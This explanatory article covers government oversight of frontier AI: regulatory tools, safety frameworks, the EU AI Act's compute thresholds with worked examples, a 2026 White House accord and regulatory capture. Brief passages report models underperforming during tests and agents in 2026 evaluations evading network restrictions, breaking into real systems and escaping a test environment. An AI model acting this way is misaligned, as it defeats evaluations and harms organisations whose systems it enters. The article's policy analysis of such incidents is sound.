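# Government Oversight of Advanced AI Development, Including the EU AI Act

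## What governments oversee and the tools they have

Governments use laws, agencies and informal arrangements to learn what the developers of the most capable AI models are doing and, in some places, to limit it. Until about 2023, governments usually learned of a new leading model when its developer announced it, according to Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The European Union, China, South Korea, California and New York have since adopted binding rules, and government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release. Governments still disagree about who should check the developers' work and whether anyone outside the company should have the power to stop a release.

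### Frontier models and their developers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. "General-purpose" means that it can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build it into many products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The definition includes models that might turn out not to be dangerous because many precautions have to start before anyone knows whether a particular model is. Legislators face the same difficulty, so many of them use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used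 to train a model, as a rough sign of what it will be able to do.

The developer is the company that trains such a model or substantially extends its abilities. There are few developers, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Belfield thinks international rules could focus on five to ten companies. Overseeing so few companies is more manageable than regulating AI in general, which would cover millions of users and businesses.

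### Where a government can step in

Before training, the developer has a plan, a budget and chips, but no model to test. At this point, a government can ask for notice, demand a written risk assessment, or require permission, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Early checks are limited because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so even an honest developer may wrongly predict what the finished model can do.

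Training the largest models takes months, and theft is a serious worry during that time because anyone who copies the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) has the model. A regulator can set security requirements, ask data-centre owners to report very large computing jobs, or arrange tests of the partly trained model.

Internal deployment begins when the developer's staff start using the model inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that outsiders see least at this stage. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and the company may let a model edit the company's code or launch new training runs, which customer chatbots cannot do. Customers, journalists and outside researchers don't use these systems, so they can't alert regulators to problems. The paper contrasts this with nuclear power, where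 inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing starts. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on such models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance.

Release is the most visible stage, and its form strongly affects how much control the developer keeps. A developer that sells access through its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. But once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall them, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

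After a model is released, users discover new abilities in it and the developer keeps changing it. Ball (2025) observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that companies alter their models' weights almost weekly, which makes it hard to apply any rule that treats a model as a finished product with a single approval date.

### The case for oversight and the sceptic's reply

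The first standard argument for oversight rests on what economists call an externality. If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm, and the developer may not lose any money. Competition makes this worse because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less careful rival.

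The other argument is that the developer knows what data it used, which safety problems came up during training and how the model did on internal tests, while officials, customers and insurers mostly do not. Publishing these details would solve only part of the problem. Brundage and colleagues note that many of them are legitimately confidential (a precise account of how a safeguard works also helps someone trying to defeat it) and that laypeople could not interpret them anyway.

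These arguments support different measures. Someone who doubts that developers will cause large harms to outsiders can still want information from them, and will favour disclosure over limits on conduct.

Sceptics reply that general law already covers most of the harms that AI rules would target. Fraud and computer intrusion are crimes whether or not the offender used AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which examines an international obligation to regulate, quotes critics who say that existing law would deal with many of the feared problems and that rules aimed at remote catastrophes should wait until regulators know more. Early rules can also write bad assumptions into law. Ball gives the example of several legal thresholds based on a model's features. Their drafters had not foreseen "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the initial phase,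 so many of the thresholds would have missed models that were plainly at the frontier.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page says that existing legislation gives some protection but not enough. Its example is a job applicant who cannot find out why an AI system rejected them, which is a real problem but a different one from a model that helps attackers. A better argument for new rules is that criminal law punishes the intruder but gives the developer little reason to find out beforehand what the model can do for intruders. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) accordingly describes frontier rules as a layer on top of sector law for harms that only the most capable models could cause.

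Deciding when to regulate remains difficult. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed. The sceptic's point is strongest against detailed technical requirements and much weaker against reporting duties, which produce the knowledge that regulators are supposed to wait for. Ball criticises model thresholds but also wants frontier AI to be governed. He would apply the rules to companies instead of models and have private bodies do the work under government supervision.

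### Liability, and tools that work before harm

Liability is the duty to pay for harm one has caused. It applies after the harm occurs, although the prospect of a lawsuit can make a company more careful beforehand. A major advantage is that officials do not have to predict what will go wrong.

Liability deters poorly when the possible damage exceeds what the company owns, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats compulsory insurance as the classic remedy, because premiums turn a remote loss into a regular bill, and cites strong evidence of the judgment-proof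 effect from environmental law. Victims may also struggle to prove that a design choice caused their injury when the model's developer, the maker of the application and the user all had a hand in it. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) adds that some harms go unnoticed.

The other tools bind the developer whether or not anyone has yet suffered harm. They run, roughly, from weak to strong.

- **Voluntary commitment:** a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 developers made one about managing severe risks.
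- **Disclosure:** a duty to publish specified information or hand it to an agency.
- **Incident reporting:** a duty to notify an agency of serious failures by a deadline, which Kwon and Casper give as 15 days in California's law and 72 hours in New York's.
- **Binding standard:** a legal requirement about conduct, such as a minimum level of protection for model weights.
- **Inspection:** the right of officials to demand documents, enter premises or examine a model.
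- **Audit:** an independent check of a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information.
- **Authorisation:** permission that a developer must have from a public body before it trains, uses or releases a model.
- **Prohibition:** an outright ban. The EU's AI Act bans nine practices, among them social scoring.

The tools are ordered by how far each formally takes the decision out of the developer's hands. In practice, a binding standard that nobody inspects may change less than a disclosure duty that competitors and reporters take seriously. Even the modest tools are not widespread. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

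### A worked example

A hypothetical company, Northmere, has just trained a general-purpose model and plans to sell access to it next month. Its engineers notice that the model finds software flaws that skilled people have missed for years. It could help defenders repair programs or attackers break into them.

| Tool | What Northmere would have to do | What would stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Keep its promise to test for hacking ability | Whether it kept the promise |
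| Disclosure | Publish its test results and safeguards | Whether it left out awkward results |
| Incident reporting | Tell an agency about serious misuse or theft of the model | Any misuse that Northmere has not noticed |
| Binding standard | Protect the weights and screen users to a set level | Whether it complies, and whether the level is high enough |
| Inspection | Open files and systems to officials | Whatever officials do not think to ask for |
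| Audit | Give independent experts confidential access | Dangers outside the standard, and later changes to the model |
| Authorisation | Wait for a public body's permission | Whether the tests behind the decision missed something |
| Prohibition | Keep the banned model or use off the market | How much defenders would have gained from it |

Evaluation is not in the table because it is a measurement that any of these tools can use. Testers, who might be Northmere's staff, a contractor or a government institute, give the model a hundred programs with known flaws and count how many it finds and how many it can turn into working attacks. Finding sixty shows that the model has the ability, but finding only two is much weaker evidence that it lacks it, because another team with better software around the model might get more out of it. Bengio and colleagues also report experiments in which models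 underperformed during tests. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that no benchmark score can verify safety before release without major advances in understanding how models reach their outputs. This is a reason not to use tests to certify that a model is safe, but they can still be used to warn of dangerous abilities.

An auditor examines the company as well as the model. At Northmere, the auditor would check whether the company ran the hundred-program test as it says it did, whether the version it tested is the one it will sell, who can copy the weights, and whether managers overruled the safety team. This requires records, system access and interviews with staff. The auditor then gives a reasoned opinion, but Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. Even if the report is damning, Northmere may release the model anyway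 unless some other rule stops it.

Under authorisation, a public body decides whether Northmere may release the model. After reading the evaluation and the audit, it can approve the release, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, for instance that only vetted security firms may use the model for the first six months. The body has to judge how much risk to the public is acceptable in return for the benefit to defenders, which test results cannot determine. Without authorisation, Northmere makes that judgement itself.

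In April 2026, Anthropic held back the general release of Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and gave access to a restricted group of partners, as Willison (2026) described in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company extended access to some 150 more organisations after several weeks of work with partners, the security industry and the US government. The episode is evidence that a developer will sometimes restrain itself at a commercial cost, but it is weak evidence about what another developer would do.

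### Safety frameworks

Auditors need a standard to check Northmere against, and at present that is often the developer's own safety framework. This is a written policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act or do AI research on their own. The frameworks center on if-then commitments, under which the developer applies a stated measure if a model reaches a stated threshold. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "High" level, at which the company must have safeguards and security controls in place, and a "Critical" level, at which it halts further development until those safeguards and controls meet a stricter standard.

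These frameworks began as voluntary commitments, and lawmakers have since built on them. California requires large developers to publish one, and the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for complying with the AI Act, requires signatories to maintain one and send each update to the regulator. This approach spares legislators from writing technical thresholds that would soon go out of date, but it also lets each company choose its own. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that developers set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, so one company's "high" risk may not match another's. Bengio and colleagues add that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power, and that outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow their frameworks.

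Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu also checked whether the company's own account of each revision disclosed the changes, including new commitments. For 64% of changes, the account didn't make clear what changed and in which direction, including 30% for which it gave no hint of the change. For example, Google DeepMind removed the example figure of a doubling over the 2020–2024 pace from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, while its announcement described the levels as "sharpened". Language models did much of the classification and Zhu alone settled the disputed cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the direction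 held when other models repeated a sample of the work.

Northmere could therefore relax its hacking threshold in the spring, release the model in the summer and pass an audit against its own framework in the autumn, because an auditor who read only the current text would find nothing wrong.

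## Cooperation between developers and policymakers

Developers cooperate with governments when they share test results, give officials early access to models, or help write the rules that will apply to them. The argument for writing rules together is that neither side can govern frontier AI well alone, because developers have the technical knowledge that good rules require and governments have the legitimate authority to make rules binding. OpenAI makes a version of this argument in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026). The company wants governments to adopt safeguards that already have broad support, learn from experience, and strengthen the rules as models improve.

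### Do the premises hold?

Developers have information that officials lack, but they do not always understand it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026. During internal tests, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems without Anthropic realising. These incidents are a stronger reason to let outsiders examine developers' records than to let developers help write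 the law.

An elected government can impose fines and answer to voters for them, which no company can do. But its laws mostly apply only within its borders, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments depend on the companies they regulate for some of their own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. Legitimacy also depends on procedure. A statute goes through a public vote and courts can review it, but neither is true of a pledge that a president signs alongside several chief executives.

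The claim that developers cannot govern themselves has the best support, and much of that support comes from the developers. In September 2026, leaders of the largest companies said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Economists would call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers would both prefer that each spend three more months on testing, but each gains most by releasing early while the other waits. Each then releases early regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up worse off than if they had waited. A promise to wait changes this only if breaking it carries a penalty, which a government can impose.

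Governments may not need developers' goodwill to oversee advanced AI. They can hire experts, pay for their own tests and compel companies to hand over documents. Where they cannot, the reason is often a lack of money or legal authority, which legislators could provide.

A legislator who needs a developer's knowledge can get it through testimony, written comments or a legal demand, and still write the text without the developer. Joint drafting therefore would not follow even if every premise of the argument for it were true. The EU took roughly this approach with its Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted while companies commented.

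Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a historical argument for starting with agreement anyway. They examined fifty older mechanisms of control, from referees to second signatures, and found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. Banking supervision, for example, began as an agreement among banks, and statute later made it binding. These examples show that voluntary schemes can become law, but they are poor evidence of how often that happens, because schemes that faded away are less likely to be on such a list.

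### Promises in 2023 and 2024

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to issue and withdraw licences for models above a certain capability level. He also called for safety standards and independent audits. Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new body would inspect the most capable projects, require audits and restrict deployment. OpenAI suggested that companies could start by adopting parts of this voluntarily. It proposed exempting models below a high capability threshold, because it considered licences and audits burdensome for them.

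In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release, protecting model weights, reporting publicly on capabilities and limits, and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. The group later grew to 16. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, to set limits above which they would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits.

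OpenAI's requests to legislators have since changed. In June 2026, Altman urged Congress to reject mandatory approvals before release and instead fund testing by the Commerce Department (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). By September, the company wanted mandatory national rules with independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). These two positions conflict if an official must be satisfied with the result of the evaluation, but not if the developer only has to complete it. OpenAI may have had good reasons to change its mind, but a legislator who had taken its advice in 2023 would have written a licensing law that its chief executive now seems to oppose.

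### Did companies keep their promises?

The most detailed check of the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani. They turned the eight commitments into a scoring rubric and graded all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero.

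Because the study relied on public disclosures, a score of zero could mean that a company had poor security or that it had good security but published nothing about it. The scores are therefore better evidence about openness than about safety. The lack of disclosure is still serious, because it prevents the public from telling whether companies kept their promises. The study recommends that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

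Compliance with the Seoul commitments was also partial. In 2025, when there were 20 signatories, METR, a research group that tests frontier models, counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks. Publishing a framework is the easiest of the commitments to check, but Zhu's comparison of successive versions shows how much a company can weaken its framework after publishing it.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report for the model. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. The commitments set no deadline for such a report and did not establish a body to settle disputes, so whether Google had broken them remained a matter of opinion.

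### The accord of September 2026

The largest current experiment in cooperation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Later White House statements list SpaceX instead of xAI because SpaceX had acquired xAI earlier in the year.

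According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company committed itself to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems without permission.
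2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and accepted that turning the steps into law over time may make sense.

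The external auditor is the most important addition, because developers had mostly been checking their own work. But the auditor assesses whether the controls operate as intended. If a company designs a weak control, the auditor can truthfully report that it works as intended. The auditor also reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government. The terms also do not specify what the auditor may see. By contrast, earlier in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had committed their companies to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

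The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed sets no penalty for breaking it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding but said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms similarly.

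Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. Both companies had joined the 2023 commitments. No developer outside the United States signed, so the accord does nothing about the foreign competition that American companies often cite as a reason not to slow down.

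Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord and circulated the draft, according to Semafor and Politico reports cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came out of a conversation with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner. Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support, and both he and government officials contributed to the wording before the lunch. Meta would not comment on Politico's account. On these accounts, an executive whose company would be subject to the rules wrote the first draft, and the process had no public comment stage.

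### The task force and its deadlines

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, is responsible for following up on the accord. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force had commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

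The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December 2026, the task force and the six companies agreed on the dates below. The dates come from a White House statement, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Create an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
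| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring its own minimum standards for these controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have independent board members meet as a committee and review its compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The deadlines make some failures easy to spot, because a reporter can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is, and any company without one will have missed a public deadline.

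The dates are much less useful for judging the quality of the work. No deadline applies to completing an audit, so a company could meet every date before its auditor had examined any models. The companies also write the minimum standards themselves. The commitment to a board review is even weaker, since the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits the companies only to "aim" for a meeting by the end of January.

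### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Developers have also proposed agreements among themselves. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes that companies agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes its two principles, that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its test environment, and they said the pause came "at a real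 competitive cost".

They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives the token that actually comes next a probability *p*ᵢ at each of *N* positions, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4, so lower scores are better.

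Perplexity takes little computation to measure and is hard to dispute once everyone uses the same text and counts tokens in the same way. But it can miss changes that matter for safety, because training a model to reason through problems, or giving it better software tools, can make it much more capable without improving its text prediction. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore fail in the same way as the legal thresholds that Ball criticised for overlooking reasoning models.

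The proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman say only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That description fits the current text, although the demand for proof of safeguards would constrain developers if someone else judged the proof. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for common measurements and incident reporting across countries.

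Antitrust law is another reason to involve governments. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may violate it, even if their motive is safety. A statute or an official exemption would remove that risk and could also set a penalty for breaking the agreement.

### Regulatory capture and lobbying

The main objection to joint rule-making is regulatory capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines this as regulation repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's interests, through the industry's intent and action. Influence alone is not capture, because a company may persuade officials of something true. Capture can produce weak rules, no rules at all, or strict rules that mainly burden smaller competitors. Licensing risks this last outcome, because an established company can afford an application process that a new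 one cannot.

Companies are spending more to influence AI policy. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in US politics, counted more than 450 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 a year earlier. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. In August 2025, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among those backing Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that supports candidates who favour light national rules. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

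OpenAI's effort to influence the EU AI Act is one of the better-documented cases of lobbying on a specific text. In 2022, the company argued to EU officials that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk by default, according to documents that *TIME* obtained and reported on in June 2023. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved that month did not treat such systems as inherently high-risk. Other companies had lobbied for the same result and there were reasonable arguments for it, so the documents cannot prove that OpenAI caused the change. They do show that OpenAI privately sought lighter obligations at a time when it wanted to be known for supporting regulation, as Altman's public statements soon made clear.

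Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of how companies influence US rules. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which means steering which problems officials discuss. Thirteen named direct advocacy, ten named influence over academic research, and nine named control over information. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak or missing regulation, or to rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. The interviews are good evidence of how companies try to influence policy, but they do not measure how often they succeed.

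Whether the September accord is a case of capture depends on what would have happened without it. Zuckerberg's drafting meets the requirement of industry action in Carpenter and Moss's definition. If the alternative was no federal action, the accord moved companies slightly towards the public interest by adding outside auditors. If it gives Congress a reason to put off a binding law, it has moved policy away from the public interest. The accord allows for later legislation, so what happens to the bills now before Congress will be better evidence of whether it is capture than its text.

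### Safeguards against capture

Defenders of industry involvement reply that regulators who lack technical knowledge write rules that do not work. A badly chosen threshold can indeed exempt the most dangerous models and burden harmless ones. But the Brussels case shows that a company can also use its superior knowledge to argue for the rule that suits it, so officials need enough knowledge of their own to tell good advice from self-serving advice.

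Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and funding AI research from sources independent of the companies. They also propose stronger transparency and ethics requirements and better access to policymaking for civil society groups. Publishing drafts and meeting records, for example, lets outsiders see which company asked for which change. Limits on moving between a regulator and a developer reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but they can also make it harder for regulators to hire experts, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the few companies that build them.

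Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for developers' promises. When asked who can stop a dangerous system, a developer should cite a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop the system that someone has used or tested under independent observation. If the company has never used or tested that power, it should say so. The December agreement includes dates, but it does not require a company to name the person who can halt a training run or a release, or to show that the halt would work.

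## Which models and companies the rules cover

The White House accord applies to the six companies that signed it. A law has to describe in general terms the models or developers it binds, and legislators must write that description before they know which future models will be dangerous. They can base it on training compute, measured capability, company size or the number of users.

### Four possible criteria

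Laws measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Developers reserve chips well ahead, so they can estimate the total before training starts and notify the regulator early. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) favour compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that is fairly easy to estimate, but they call it an "imperfect proxy" for capability. A compute threshold excludes developers that get strong results from little computation, and it can include others only because they use computation wastefully.

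Measured capability is closer to what worries legislators, since a model that can break into hospital computers is dangerous however little it cost to train. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a company cannot plan for the law until it has test results. The US government uses a classified capability threshold to decide which models it tests before release.

A threshold based on company size, measured by revenue or research spending, is easy to check from company accounts and exempts universities and start-ups. But it also exempts small firms with dangerous models, and a revenue threshold can miss a new laboratory that has billions in investment but sells nothing yet.

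The number of users shows how many people a fault could reach, which matters for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to millions. It is a poor measure of the risk from a model that one attacker could use to do great damage, and a model that its developer keeps internal has no outside users.

The EU's AI Act combines three of these criteria. It defines systemic-risk models by their capability and presumes that models trained with enough compute have that capability. When the Commission classifies a model individually, it also considers the number of users, among other criteria. For that purpose, the Act presumes that a model has a large reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

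### The figures in the law

| Law | Training compute | Company size |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | More than 10²³ FLOP (Commission guideline) | No threshold |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption) | No threshold |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Annual revenue above $500 million |

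The two American states reserve their fullest duties for developers that pass both thresholds. South Korea's law also uses training compute.

The lower European figure applies to models that generate text or speech, or that make images or video from text. It is only indicative. The rules do not cover a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP purely to transcribe speech, because it does only one task, but they can cover an unusually versatile model trained with less compute than the threshold. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

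The Act itself sets the higher figure, 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider then has extra duties to assess and reduce systemic risk.

That figure dates from 2023. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The Commission can change the number without a new law. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that reviewing the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, while work on the other criteria for systemic risk would wait. Raising the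 number without improving those criteria would shorten the list of covered models, but it would also make it easier to miss capable models trained with little compute.

### Calculating training compute

For a standard language model, the Commission's guidelines give an approximation:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*C* is the compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two to process the token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula applies to models that use all their parameters for every token, which some designs do not do.

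Suppose Northmere, the hypothetical developer with the hacking model, trains 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Northmere first trains its model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10% below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. It then trains the model further on programming problems, which takes another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The law counts cumulative compute, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the presumption of systemic risk applies.

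Northmere must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total before the main training run, so a company that had planned the extra training from the start would have to give notice before the model existed.

A company can also calculate the total number of operations from its chips by multiplying their number, running time in seconds, peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, 5,000 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed for 42 days, perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. A regulator with data-centre records could use this method to check Northmere's first estimate.

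The guidelines allow an error of 30%, so if a company honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵. If Northmere generates 100 practice answers with a model and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. It can leave out the compute used for safety tests and failed experiments.

### Rebuttal and designation

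A provider that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can argue in its notification that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. The provider carries the burden of proof and would normally submit actual or forecast benchmark results and details of the model's design and data. The extra duties for that class continue to apply while the European Commission decides. Safeguards do not help the provider's case, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage a systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

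The standard for "most advanced" rises as leading models improve, so providers can more easily argue that a model just above 10²⁵ FLOP falls outside the class. This partly answers the complaint that the threshold is out of date, but the Commission has to examine each such model individually, which takes staff time that a higher threshold would save.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Designation is the main way to cover models that the threshold misses, but it works only if someone notices them.

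### Companies that modify another company's model

Many firms take an existing model and train it further. Under the Commission's guideline, such a firm becomes the provider of the modified model if the further training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Its documentation duties then cover only the changes it made.

Suppose a second hypothetical company, Calder, buys Northmere's model before Northmere does the extra training, and uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train it further. This is more than 3 × 10²⁴, a third of the original 9 × 10²⁴, so Calder becomes a provider. The original training compute also counts toward the total for Calder's model. That total is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the model in the systemic-risk class.

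If Calder uses only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the guideline does not make it a provider, even though Northmere would have crossed the systemic-risk line by doing the same training itself. But if Northmere keeps its compute secret and Calder cannot estimate it, the guideline replaces the original model's compute with the general-purpose figure of 10²³ FLOP, which lowers the threshold to a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. Calder would easily exceed this and become a provider because it does not know how much compute Northmere used. The European Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present and describes the rule as mainly for the future.

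### Distillation, run-time compute and open weights

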